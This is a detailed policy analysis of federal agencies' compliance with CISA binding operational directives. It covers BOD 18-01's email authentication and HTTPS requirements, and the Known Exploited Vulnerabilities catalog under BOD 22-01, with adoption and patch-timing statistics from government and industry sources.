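The directive lets some unsupported devices stay on agency networks for up to 18 months, although Paganini reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director at the time, said such devices "should never remain on enterprise networks". A year-long AI takeoff that began on the day of such an order would end before agencies had to remove all the devices.

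Agencies can act faster if they disconnect a device without waiting for its replacement. In a 2025 emergency directive on Cisco equipment, CISA ordered them to disconnect unsupported devices by September 26. Disconnecting a device removes the immediate risk but also cuts off any service that depended on it, unless the agency has a spare or can route traffic another way.

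## The email authentication and web encryption order of 2017

On October 16, 2017, DHS issued BOD 18-01, which required agencies to make their email harder to forge and their web traffic harder to intercept. Much of the work was changing settings, and outside scans could check most of the results. The order is therefore a good test of how quickly agencies can act when they have little hardware to replace. At the one-year deadline, 57 to 74 percent of federal domains had the strictest email protection, depending on the count, but only 6 of 83 agencies had met every requirement.

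### Stopping forged email

The basic email protocol does not verify the sender's address, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from a government office. According to CISA's *BOD 18-01* page, every message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address to pass the message along, while the reader usually sees only the From address, and the two can differ.

Suppose a criminal sends a taxpayer a message with refunds@agency.gov as the From address. In the envelope address, the criminal uses a domain of their own, mailer.example. If the taxpayer's mail server supports the standards in BOD 18-01, it goes through these steps:

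1. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The taxpayer's server looks up the list for the envelope domain. The message would fail if the envelope said agency.gov, but the criminal has published a list for mailer.example, so it passes.
2. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server verifies it with a public key that the signing domain has published. The criminal cannot sign for agency.gov without its private key but can sign for mailer.example, so the message passes again.
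3. Under Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), the server compares the From domain with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM. At least one has to match. Only mailer.example passed, so the message fails.
4. The server looks up the DMARC policy that agency.gov has published. If the policy is "none", the server delivers the message as usual. If it is "quarantine", the message goes to the junk folder, where the taxpayer may still find it. If it is "reject", the server refuses the message.

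Domain owners can also ask mail providers for reports on messages that use their domain, and these reports may be the only way an agency learns of a forgery.

DMARC stops only messages that forge the agency's exact domain. A criminal can still write from a lookalike such as agency-refunds.com, or from a hacked account at the agency. DMARC also works only if the recipient's server checks for it. BOD 18-01 covered the mail that agencies send. CISA strongly recommended that they also check incoming mail but did not require it, so an agency could comply fully while its employees still received forgeries.

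A policy of "reject" can also block genuine mail, which helps explain why agencies had a full year to adopt it. A forwarded message often fails SPF because it arrives from a server that is not on the sender's list, and a mailing list that edits a message breaks its DKIM signature. CISA advised agencies to start with "none" and use the reports to find all their legitimate senders. It pointed them to a 13-step schedule from Google, in which a domain's owner applies "quarantine" to 1 percent of failing messages, then 5 percent and so on, before phasing in "reject" the same way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, removed this percentage setting when it revised DMARC in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

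The directive's other main email requirement, STARTTLS, protects messages mainly from attackers who read traffic but don't alter it. A mail server that supports STARTTLS announces that it can accept encrypted mail, and the sending server can then encrypt the connection. Because encryption is optional for both servers, an attacker who can alter the traffic may delete the announcement so that the message is sent unencrypted.

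### Encrypting web traffic

Anyone on the path between a visitor and a website can read or change data sent over HTTP, the original protocol for web pages. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to confirm that the visitor has reached the right site.

A website that supports HTTPS can still leave visitors exposed, because a browser may try the unencrypted version first. With HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), the site sends an instruction that makes the browser use only HTTPS from then on and prevents visitors from clicking past certificate warnings. The first visit remains unprotected because the browser receives the instruction only after connecting to the site.

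Preloading closes this gap by putting the domain on a list that browser makers build into their software. Preloading covers every subdomain, so the agency does not have to find and configure each one. But any internal site on that domain that lacks HTTPS becomes unreachable in major browsers. The directive required agencies only to give DHS a list of domains suitable for preloading.

Agencies also had to turn off four outdated encryption methods on their web and mail servers. Two of them, SSLv2 and SSLv3, are protocols from 1995 and 1996. Researchers had shown that merely offering SSLv2 on a server can expose traffic protected by newer protocols, and a 2014 attack made SSLv3 insecure. The other two, RC4 and 3DES, are ciphers, the algorithms that scramble the data. NIST had marked RC4 as "not approved" for federal systems in 2014, and in 2017 it urged all users to abandon 3DES. According to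 CISA, the web requirements would fix seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities its scans were finding across agencies.

### The 2015 policy and the new deadlines

The requirement to use HTTPS was already more than two years old when the 2017 order was issued. In June 2015, OMB had ordered agencies to provide all public websites only through a secure connection, in a memorandum it reproduces in *The HTTPS-Only Standard*. Scott (2015), in *HTTPS Everywhere for Government*, gave the deadline as December 31, 2016, and announced a public dashboard to track progress.

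Agencies made rapid progress but did not finish on time. From June 2015 to January 2017, the share of the government's roughly 1,000 main .gov domains that used HTTPS rose from about 30 to 75 percent, and the share with HSTS rose from 2 to 43 percent. These figures come from *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) by 18F, then a technology team in the General Services Administration (GSA). The rates were lower when 18F included about 26,000 subdomains, many of them abandoned or meant only for testing. Most large agencies did not have a complete list of their subdomains.

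Adoption rose sharply in the month before the deadline, especially for HSTS. 18F credited the policy with most of the improvement, noting that in October 2016 only about 33 percent of the world's million most popular websites supported HTTPS and 3 percent used HSTS, close to where the federal government had started 16 months earlier.

BOD 18-01 repeated the HTTPS requirement and gave it a new deadline, 13 and a half months after the old one.

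| Deadline | Email | Web |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2018 (90 days) | STARTTLS on all internet-facing mail servers; SPF and DMARC records on all main domains, with a policy of at least "none" | |
| February 13, 2018 (120 days) | SSLv2, SSLv3, RC4 and 3DES turned off | HTTPS and HSTS on all public sites; the same four methods turned off; list of domains for preloading |
| October 16, 2018 (one year) | DMARC policy of "reject" on all main domains and all hosts that send mail | |

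Agencies also had to submit a plan within 30 days and, from day 60, report every 30 days until they had finished.

### High scores by domain, low scores by agency

GAO analyzed CISA's scans of 83 agencies. In May 2019, 19 months after the order, agencies had met each requirement on about 83 to 99 percent of their domains, but almost none had met all the requirements on all their domains.

| Date of scan | Agencies that met everything due | Share of 83 |
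|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 3 | 4% |
| October 2018 | 6 | 7% |
| May 2019 | 6 | 7% |

The March count left out the "reject" policy, which was not yet due, so agencies had to meet a higher standard in October. Between October and May, three agencies reached full compliance and three others lost it. Full compliance takes constant upkeep because an agency can lose it by putting a new system online without the right settings.

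The two sets of figures are compatible because a single faulty domain makes an agency noncompliant. If an agency has 20 domains and each has an independent 95 percent chance of passing, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent.

Domains at the same agency tend to pass or fail together, since many share a mail system or web host. If they always did, a 95 percent pass rate by domain would mean that 95 percent of similarly sized agencies were fully compliant. Only 7 percent of agencies actually were, so almost all of them had some faulty domains, and the problem was not limited to a handful of negligent agencies.

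For security, the rate by domain is more informative than the rate by agency. An agency with one faulty test site among 300 counts as noncompliant, but it is much safer than it was before the order. Even so, attackers can look up any domain's DMARC policy in public records and choose a poorly protected one to forge.

### Email providers that could not drop 3DES

More than 50 agencies could not comply with the 3DES requirement on their own because they depended on email providers that would not let them turn the cipher off, according to a March 2019 CISA report that GAO cites. These agencies included 7 of the 12 in GAO's sample.

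Several agencies reported the problem to DHS, which began to negotiate with the providers on their behalf. On September 20, 2018, seven months after the deadline, DHS temporarily excused the affected agencies. Its *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01* acknowledged a "significant constraint" after discussions with agency leaders and industry. One provider began to retire 3DES in February 2019 but set no firm end date. By June 2019, another had released a tool that let agencies remove the cipher themselves.

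Officials outside CISA told GAO that DHS had not coordinated with them on vendor issues before issuing the directive. If DHS had made a few calls to the largest email providers beforehand, it would probably have learned that a 120-day deadline was unrealistic for more than half of the 99 agencies that CISA tracked.

The delay probably did little harm to security. 3DES is weaker than modern ciphers but still much stronger than DES, the older standard it came from, and two mail servers that both support a better cipher will normally use it. The delay matters more because it shows the risk of orders that depend on a few large suppliers. A provider that serves dozens of agencies can delay them all, although it can also bring them all into compliance with a single change.

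DMARC's complexity also caused delays. CISA officials told GAO that many agencies struggled with it, and DHS arranged training and webinars for those that lacked the expertise.

### Websites and senders that the scans missed

Inspectors general at two agencies found that the official scans covered only part of what the directive required.

The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found that 92 percent of the department websites it tested met the requirements, close to the 94 percent on GSA's public dashboard (*Department of the Interior Generally Complied with Email and Web Security Mandates*). But it also found 357 public websites that were missing from the dashboard, and only 48 percent of those complied. The dashboard missed them because GSA's tool could not test sites reached through a numerical address or an unusual port. The department had set up DMARC on 134 of its 144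 domains, but the email service that all its employees used did not meet the encryption rules.

The National Archives had a similar gap. A DHS scan in June 2018 found it 94 percent compliant for websites and 73 percent for email. Springs (2018), the agency's inspector general, reported in *NARA's Compliance with Binding Operational Directive 18-01* that these figures left out websites run by contractors, some of which collected personal information, and companies that sent email on the agency's behalf. The agency's security staff knew of two such companies, but Springs found others, including one that notified employees when the agency activated its emergency plan. If that company's messages failed authentication, a policy of "reject" could have blocked them in an emergency.

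Interior's unlisted sites complied about half as often as its listed ones, perhaps because no one was sending the department reports about them. GAO's figures of 83 to 99 percent may therefore be too high for government systems as a whole, though two agencies are too small a sample to estimate by how much.

### Independent counts of DMARC adoption

DMARC records are public, so anyone with a list of federal domains can count them. Agari, an email security company that is now part of Fortra, counted them throughout the year. The table combines counts from Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*, Anderson's *DMARC Adoption by Federal Agencies Increases 38% in 30 Days*, MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* and AutoSPF's *Email Authentication in Government and Critical Infrastructure*.

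| Date | Domains with a DMARC policy | Domains with a policy of "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 (order issued) | about 18% | under 10% |
| November 2017 | 34% | |
| December 18, 2017 | 47% | |
| July 2018 | 81% | 52% |
| September 2018 | 83% | 64% |
| October 15, 2018 (day before deadline) | 85% | 74% |

Agencies took about nine months to set a DMARC policy of "reject" on half of their domains, and they sped up as the deadline approached. The share of domains at "reject" rose by about 10 percentage points in roughly the last month, twice the average monthly pace up to July. On the day before the deadline, 111 of the 1,144 domains still had a policy of "none" and 167 had no policy at all.

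Many agencies had also missed the 90-day deadline for a basic DMARC record. Valimail, another email security company, counted 698 domains with DMARC records on January 15, 2018, or 53 percent of the total. Only 589 of those records were valid, or about 45 percent of all domains. A month later, 699 domains had valid records, or about 53 percent.

The companies disagreed about the final result. Valimail found that 57 percent of federal domains had an enforced policy on October 15, 2018, compared with Agari's 74 percent. Federal News Network cited a third figure, 60.5 percent, from the security company Proofpoint. Valimail and Agari used different lists of domains, which explains part of the gap between them. Agari checked 1,144, while Valimail was monitoring 1,315 a week before the deadline, SecurityWeek reported. But even if none of the extra 171 domains had complied, Agari's 851 domains at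 "reject" would be 65 percent of Valimail's list. Valimail may also have excluded faulty records, as it did in January. All three companies sell DMARC services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

Agencies often protected the easiest domains first. In September 2018, 60 percent of the domains at "reject" never sent email, according to MediaPost's *U.S. Agencies Comply As DMARC Email Deadline Nears*. Agari's figures for that month show that about 290 of the roughly 730 domains at "reject" did send mail. Protecting unused domains is worthwhile because criminals can forge them as easily as active ones, and it is simple because there is no genuine mail to block by mistake. The Executive Office of the President was well behind, with no policy on 52 percent of its domains.

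Federal agencies nevertheless adopted DMARC much faster than most organizations. In October 2017, 4.6 percent of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record and 0.6 percent had a policy of "reject", according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). In July 2018, 67 percent of the Fortune 500 had no DMARC policy, compared with 19 percent of federal domains.

Other organizations still lag behind where federal agencies were in 2018. An August 2026 scan covered 99,300 of the most popular web domains, according to Internet Society Pulse. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) reports that 57,691 of them had a DMARC record and 20,537 (about 21 percent of all domains scanned) had a policy of "reject". EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that 22.9 percent of a broader group of 1.8 million domains used either "quarantine" or "reject".

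Recent figures for federal agencies alone are scarce and inconsistent. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) puts federal civilian agencies' adherence to BOD 18-01 at over 99 percent. AutoSPF, which sells email authentication tools, reports that 81.6 percent of federal .gov domains had a DMARC policy of "reject" in 2023. Both could be right if the higher figure includes domains with a weaker policy, but AutoSPF's figure is slightly below the lowest rate that GAO found for any requirement in 2019. Either the lists of domains differ or agencies have made little progress since then. Valimail (2026) found that about half of all US government domains enforce DMARC and nearly 22 percent have no valid record, but its count includes state and local governments, which BOD 18-01 does not cover.

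Chile, which Mellafe uses as a comparison, had no such mandate. Of the 915 public and private organizations that Chile has designated as vital, 84 percent had faulty email authentication settings. Mellafe puts Chile about eight years behind the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in requiring email authentication.

### Web encryption at the deadline and after

Almost all of the most popular federal websites had adopted HTTPS by late October 2017, according to the Internet Society, a nonprofit. But only 51 percent of federal websites had completed the move by February 2018, the month of the directive's deadline, according to a GSA figure cited in *Urban vs. rural divide in HTTPS implementation for hospital websites in Illinois* (Robinson, 2018). This is lower than 18F's figure of 75 percent for the end of 2016, probably because 18F counted only main domains and did not require HSTS.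 For comparison, Robinson found properly configured HTTPS on 54 percent of hospital websites in Illinois.

Nearly a quarter of federal websites still did not use HTTPS in late 2018, according to The SSL Store's *Nearly 25% of federal websites still aren't using HTTPS*. By May 2019, compliance with each web requirement was 83 percent or more, according to GAO. Even if HTTPS compliance was near the top of GAO's range by then, agencies had taken almost four years from OMB's original order to reach that level.

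Most other governments were further behind. In *Accept the Risk and Continue*, Singanamalla, Jang and colleagues (2020) tested 135,408 government websites worldwide and found valid HTTPS on fewer than 30 percent. In separate tests of official website lists, the rate was 81 percent in the United States and 38 percent in South Korea, which has similar levels of internet use. US rules required HTTPS, while South Korean law required only general measures against forgery and data theft. South Korea had also relied on a national certificate system that major browsers did not trust, which accounts for some of its invalid certificates. The American list included state, local and military websites too, so the 81 percent figure does not measure compliance with BOD 18-01.

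### Did forged email and interception decline?

These figures show that agencies adopted the protections. There is much less evidence on whether people received fewer forged messages as a result.

In 2017, 12.4 percent of email claiming to come from .gov domains was unauthorized, according to Proofpoint. Some of the unauthorized email may have been genuine, sent by contractors that agencies had not yet added to their lists of authorized senders. The figure gives a baseline, but there seems to be no comparable one for later years.

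Federal incident statistics are inconclusive. Agencies reported 31,107 cybersecurity incidents in fiscal year 2018, down 12 percent from 35,277 the year before, according to OMB's *FISMA FY 2018 Annual Report to Congress* (2019). The total includes all kinds of incidents, even lost equipment, and the fiscal year ended two weeks before the deadline for "reject". OMB cautioned against drawing conclusions because reporting rules had changed, and noted that attackers were still heavily targeting email, in a passage quoted in Security Magazine's *Federal Agencies Faced 31,107 Cybersecurity Incidents in 2018*.

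Federal News Network reported that Thomas McDermott, a DHS official, said on the day of the deadline that DMARC and similar measures had "meaningfully reduced exposure and risk" but would not end phishing. He gave no figures, though DHS could have used agencies' DMARC reports to estimate how many forged messages providers delivered before and after each domain moved to "reject". These reports count the messages that pass and fail authentication at participating mail providers, and BOD 18-01 required agencies to send DHS copies once it had set up a place to collect them.

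Exact-domain forgeries probably fell, because a server that honors a "reject" policy does not deliver them. The effect on phishing as a whole is less certain, since criminals could switch to lookalike domains at little cost.

Interception is even harder to measure, because someone who copies unencrypted traffic may leave no trace. The best substitute is the share of visits that HTTPS protects. At the start of 2017, 18F looked at about 1,700 federal websites that received 475 million visits a month. HTTPS covered a much larger share of visits than of subdomains, so most visitors were probably already safe from casual eavesdropping before DHS issued BOD 18-01. For them, the directive's main benefits were HSTS and the removal of old encryption methods, which protect against more active attackers.

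## The catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities

BOD 19-02 set deadlines by severity. On November 3, 2021, CISA added a different criterion with BOD 22-01, which required agencies to fix any flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a new public list of flaws that attackers had used. CISA's figures show that agencies fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones, but CISA has published much less about how often agencies meet the deadlines. The best available estimate, from a private company's scans in 2023, is that agencies missed almost half of the deadlines even for critical flaws that they had one week to fix.

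### From severity to evidence of attack

Agencies could not fix every flaw, and severity scores were a poor guide to which ones to fix first. When CISA announced the directive, it said that more than 18,000 flaws had been identified in 2020 alone. Its guidance cites a study of data going back to 2019, which found that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 percent of known flaws. At that rate, they would exploit at most about 720 of the 18,000.

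A severity score does not depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. According to CISA, many flaws rated critical are so complex, or need such unusual conditions, that no one is known to have exploited them outside a laboratory. Attackers often combine flaws with lower scores, a practice known as chaining. They might use one rated "medium" to get into a network and another to gain administrator privileges. An agency that fixed flaws strictly in order of severity would spend much of its time on ones that no one was exploiting and leave some dangerous ones until last.

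BOD 22-01 also covered far more machines, because it was the first government-wide order to set patching deadlines for systems inside agency networks as well as those facing the internet. BOD 19-02 stayed in force, so agencies still had 15 days to fix a critical flaw on a public server, whether or not CISA had listed it. For systems inside the network, the two directives set deadlines only for listed flaws.

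### Conditions for listing

CISA lists a flaw once it meets three conditions:

1. The flaw has a CVE number, so that everyone can tell which flaw CISA means.
2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. A failed attack counts, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a demonstration does not.
3. There is a clear way to fix it, usually an update from the manufacturer.

CISA's evidence that a flaw has been exploited comes from security companies, researchers, other governments, paid intelligence services and its own investigations of break-ins. Its analysts also search public reports every day. If they do not fully trust a report, they note the flaw internally and wait for better evidence.

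Checking a single flaw can take days. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a CISA blog article by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, describes how staff search forums, mailing lists and manufacturers' websites for a patch. If they find none, they press the manufacturer to release one or clarify its advice. Evidence of attacks can also be hard to confirm, because skilled intruders leave few traces and manufacturers may not track the first attacks on their products.

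Tod Beardsley, who ran the catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, has said that staff also had to confirm that an attack mattered to federal interests (runZero, *From two weeks to three days*). These interests included state and local governments, critical infrastructure and allied countries, so the catalog also contains flaws that may be rare at federal agencies.

CISA added most of the catalog's entries in the first 14 months. It added 187 flaws in 2023 and 185 in 2024, bringing the total to 1,238, according to Cyble's *A Look at CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2024). It must therefore have listed about 870 before 2023, or roughly 60 a month, compared with 15 a month over the next two years. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the catalog had more than 1,500 entries by February 2026, so the pace has risen slightly,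 to about 19 a month since the end of 2024.

Many entries are for old flaws or for products that manufacturers no longer support. CISA includes them because agencies may not have patched or retired every old system. Attackers also seem to expect that some systems remain unpatched. CyberScoop reports that 65 percent of the flaws in the catalog in February had been used in attacks during the previous year.

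### Deadlines, disconnection and reporting

By default, agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could change these deadlines when the risk to the government was grave. In June 2026, BOD 26-04 replaced them with tiered deadlines that depend on several kinds of risk.

CISA soon departed from the default deadlines. From early 2022, it gave agencies three weeks to fix most new entries, according to the due dates examined in Edwards's *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Edwards works for Bitsight, which rates organizations' security by scanning them from outside. CISA reserved one-week deadlines for urgent cases, and those flaws were nearly twice as likely as others to have been used in ransomware attacks. One-week deadlines became more common again in early 2024, according to The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV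 list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. Goldstein and his coauthors gave different deadlines of 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 days for the rest, which match neither the directive nor the due dates that Edwards found. Any on-time rate for the catalog therefore averages over deadlines of very different lengths.

Agencies had to disconnect or isolate any system they could not fix in time. To isolate a system, an agency could move it to a separate part of the network, put a proxy in front of it, or uninstall the vulnerable product, then restore normal access after patching. This rule was stricter than BOD 19-02, which let agencies keep overdue systems running while they worked on a fix. CISA's published results do not separate patched systems from disconnected ones, so it is unclear how often agencies disconnected or isolated systems they could not fix in time.

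Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures, including assigning responsibility for each step and setting up internal checks. They could report their progress quarterly at first, and later reported through the CDM dashboard or every two weeks. In December 2021, CISA began automatically flagging flaws from the catalog on agencies' dashboards, so staff did not have to compare the catalog with their scan results by hand. CISA had to send a yearly status report to the secretary of homeland security, the director of OMB and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

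Some fixes depended on outside companies. When a listed flaw was in a component of another company's product, the agency had to get the patch from the product's maker, which might not have one yet. Commercial cloud providers had to report unfixed flaws to the agencies they served, which passed the information on to CISA.

### CISA's results for 2023

When the catalog passed 1,000 entries in 2023, Goldstein and colleagues reported on the first two years:

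- Agencies had fixed more than 12 million findings, over 7 million of them in 2023.
- The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies. It had fallen by 31 percent among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that use CISA's scanning service.
- The mean time to fix a listed flaw was nine days shorter than for other flaws, and 36 days shorter on internet-facing systems.

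Goldstein, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave Congress the same federal figures. He also said that agencies' exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems had fallen by 79 percent from fiscal year 2022 to 2023, although the catalog had grown, The Record reported.

The 12 million findings appear to be counted per machine, since they average about 12,000 for each flaw in the catalog. The total shows that agencies did a great deal of work, but calculating an on-time rate would also require the number of findings still open and the number fixed late.

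The 72 percent fall in the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days has no baseline, so the final share is unknown. It would be 14 percent if the share started at 50 percent, but 1.4 percent if it started at 5 percent. Many of the roughly 870 flaws CISA listed in the first 14 months were years old, so part of the drop probably came from clearing a backlog, as may have happened under BOD 15-01.

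The 31 percent figure helps separate the effect of the order from the effect of the list, because the other organizations could read the same catalog but did not have to act on it. If both groups had started with 100 long-exposed flaws out of the same total, the other organizations would have ended with 69 and the agencies with 28, or 59 percent fewer. But the groups may have differed from the start. The other organizations had chosen to sign up for CISA's scans, so they may already have been more careful than most and had less room to improve. The agencies may have started with a larger backlog.

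Of all these numbers, the time savings come closest to measuring speed, though they show only the difference between two groups' average repair times. Listed flaws on internet-facing systems took an average of 36 days less to fix than the flaws CISA compared them with, so those other flaws must have taken more than 36 days on average. BOD 19-02 allowed no more than 30 days for any critical or high-severity flaw on such systems. The comparison group must therefore have included many less severe flaws, flaws inside agency networks or late fixes.

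### Bitsight's study of 1.4 million organizations

Bitsight's figures are much less favorable. Edwards studied 1.4 million organizations worldwide throughout 2023, excluding internet and cloud service providers. Bitsight's scans could detect 7,772 flaws from outside without breaking in, and 195 of these were in the KEV catalog, about a fifth of its entries at the time. About 35 percent of the organizations had at least one listed flaw during the year.

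Edwards used survival analysis, a method from medical research. It counts a flaw that is still open when the study ends as having lasted at least until then, which avoids the bias of averages that cover only closed flaws.

By this method, organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. They fixed about 40 percent of listed flaws by CISA's deadline, although the deadline was only a recommendation for almost all of them.

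The 3.5-fold difference in the medians overstates the effect of listing. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the study were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others, and organizations tend to fix critical flaws sooner. Organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. There was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Even these ratios may reflect publicity about the attacks as much as the catalog.

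On average, federal agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws by the deadline than other organizations did. This is a relative difference, not an on-time rate, and the absolute gap was about 15 percentage points. Edwards gives the example of critical flaws with a one-week deadline, of which agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time and other organizations 34.2 percent. Agencies therefore missed the deadline for nearly half of these flaws, although the flaws were among the most urgent in the catalog and agencies were required to fix them.

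The two average differences also imply rough overall rates. If 15 points is 63 percent of the other organizations' rate, that rate was about 24 percent, and the agencies' rate was about 39 percent. Both are below the 40 percent for all organizations, but Edwards weighted that figure by the number of detections, so common flaws counted for more.

Bitsight's on-time rates are probably somewhat too low. Sixteen of the 195 flaws had an on-time rate of zero, and at least one of these zeros came from the way Bitsight collected its data. Bitsight could not detect one flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, until September 2023, long after attackers had started using it. By then, its scans missed the organizations that had patched on time and counted only the late ones. This problem affects agencies and other organizations alike, so it distorts their on-time rates more than the gap between those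 rates.

The federal lead may have other causes as well. Larger organizations fixed listed flaws faster in Bitsight's data, and many federal agencies are large.

### Why the two sets of figures do not match

Bitsight's median of 174 days and CISA's saving of nine days are compatible because they measure different things. CISA compared means for federal agencies, while Edwards calculated medians for organizations of every kind. CISA also had data from inside agency networks, where automatic updates can fix thousands of workstations overnight. Bitsight saw only internet-facing systems and flaws that a scan can detect without attacking the system. It counted days from when it first detected a flaw. CISA did not say when the count behind its averages began or how it treated flaws that were still open.

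The unit of counting may matter most. Bitsight recorded when an organization was first and last vulnerable to a flaw, so the organization had to fix every visible machine before the flaw counted as closed. CISA's total of 12 million seems to count each machine separately. An agency with 1,000 vulnerable machines might patch 990 in the first week and the last ten after six months. A count by machine would show 99 percent fixed within a week, while a count by organization would show that the fix took six months, during which an attacker could have used any of the last ten machines.

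### Results since 2023

CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, which describes the situation around the end of 2024, reports that federal agencies have fixed 99 percent of the listed flaws that CISA identified on their internet-facing systems since fiscal year 2021. This figure includes late fixes, so it is compatible with Bitsight's finding that agencies missed many deadlines. It suggests that few listed flaws stay open indefinitely on public systems, at least among those CISA's scans can find.

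CISA has more recent timing data for infrastructure operators that use its scanning service voluntarily. In the two years to August 2024, their average time to fix listed flaws fell by 50 percent for critical ones and 25 percent for high-severity ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA does not appear to have published similar figures for federal agencies in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

The best evidence for 2025 is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). It covers organizations generally, most of which had no duty to follow CISA's deadlines. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. They fixed another 58 percent on some machines but not all, and did not touch the remaining 16 percent, according to the news site Blizine (2026). The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. CyberScoop reports that the figures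 cover more than 13,000 organizations and that the time is counted from the detection of a flaw.

The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organizations fully fixed. If they fixed only 26 percent, fewer than half, the median for all flaws would be longer than the period Verizon observed.

The median number of listed flaws that an organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16 in 2025. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records of such flaws on individual machines over four years, which the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of the affected machines were still vulnerable, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the number of cases had also risen, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. By these figures, organizations closed about 343 million cases within four weeks, nearly 60 percent more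 than the roughly 216 million they closed the year before. Some of the growth in cases may have come from Qualys monitoring more machines, but the rise in the median number of flaws suggests that each organization's workload also grew.

The measures that these studies use are easy to confuse:

| Source | Whose systems | What it measures | Result for listed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Federal agencies | Mean time to fix, compared with other flaws | 9 days shorter; 36 days if internet-facing |
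| Edwards | 1.4 million organizations | Median time until an organization no longer has the flaw on any visible system, with open cases included | 174 days |
| Verizon | Over 13,000 organizations | Median time to fix a flaw fully, probably without open cases | 43 days |
| Abbasi | Organizations in Qualys's data | Median time from detection to closure, apparently for each machine | 9 days |

Qualys's median stayed at nine days, while Verizon's rose by 11 days. Organizations patched a typical machine as quickly as before but took longer to patch the last one.

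Verizon suggested that organizations may be close to a limit on how quickly they can patch. runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes Verizon as saying that even the best fix only 30 to 40 percent of cases in the first week after detection. Abbasi attributes the limit to steps that depend on people, such as deciding what to patch, waiting for scheduled maintenance and getting approval. Qualys has an interest in that explanation because it sells software that automates this work, but the delays Abbasi names are common in large organizations. If the same limit applies to federal agencies, they could not meet a deadline of less than a week for most machines without changing how they patch.

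### Does CISA list flaws too late?

Critics object that a flaw often appears in the catalog only after attackers have been using it for some time. CISA replies that it updates the catalog within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation, but that window covers only the last part of the delay. Before CISA can add a flaw, someone has to notice an attack, work out which flaw the attacker used and report it. CISA then has to accept the evidence, and a fix has to exist.

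The delay, measured from a flaw's publication, is usually one to two weeks and is growing. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) gives the typical figures for newly published flaws.

| Year of listing | Typical time from publication to listing |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 days |
| 2024 | 9 days |
| 2025 | 12 days |
| 2026 (to July) | 14 days |

CISA listed about 48 percent of the new flaws within a week of publication. Barracuda, a security company, concludes that attackers were almost certainly using these flaws before they became public. This is true of many of them, but attackers could have first used a flaw on the third day after publication if CISA listed it on the sixth.

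Other counts give much longer delays because they include old flaws. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* puts the average at 50 days and the median at ten. In Bitsight's sample, flaws with a three-week deadline had a median age of ten months when CISA listed them. Attackers may not have used some of these flaws until years after publication, so their age is a poor measure of how fast CISA works. Counting from the publication date can also understate the delay, because a manufacturer may announce and patch a flaw weeks before the CVE record appears, as Google did with a Chrome flaw in 2021.

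A better test is the time between the first known attack and the listing. Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, keeps its own list of exploited flaws, and its median was five days, half of CISA's. CISA's 2021 guidance suggests a similar gap, stating that attackers had used half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. Neither comparison tracks the same flaws from attack to listing, but both suggest that CISA typically lists a new flaw several days to two weeks after attacks begin.

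CISA typically lists a flaw 14 days after publication, and the default deadline is 14 days after that, so an agency could leave the flaw open for four weeks after publication and still comply.

CISA investigated a 2024 break-in at a large agency that it did not name. The case involved a critical flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and other geographic data. The flaw let anyone on the internet run commands on the server without a password.

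| Date in 2024 | Days since disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 0 | The flaw becomes public |
| July 11 | 11 | Attackers use it to enter the agency's first GeoServer |
| July 15 | 15 | CISA lists the flaw |
| July 24 | 24 | Attackers use it to enter a second GeoServer |
| July 31 | 31 | The agency notices the intrusion |

CISA listed the flaw four days after the attack on the first server and nine days before the attack on the second. The agency had not yet patched the second server and did not have to, because the KEV deadline had not passed. The attackers also moved to a web server and a database server, and on the way tried to gain more privileges with Dirty COW, a Linux flaw from 2016 that CISA had listed in March 2022. An earlier listing or a shorter deadline would have helped. BOD 19-02 might also have required an earlier fix, because the agency would have had to patch the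 second server before the attack if CISA's scanner had found the flaw by July 8. CISA does not mention such a detection in its account.

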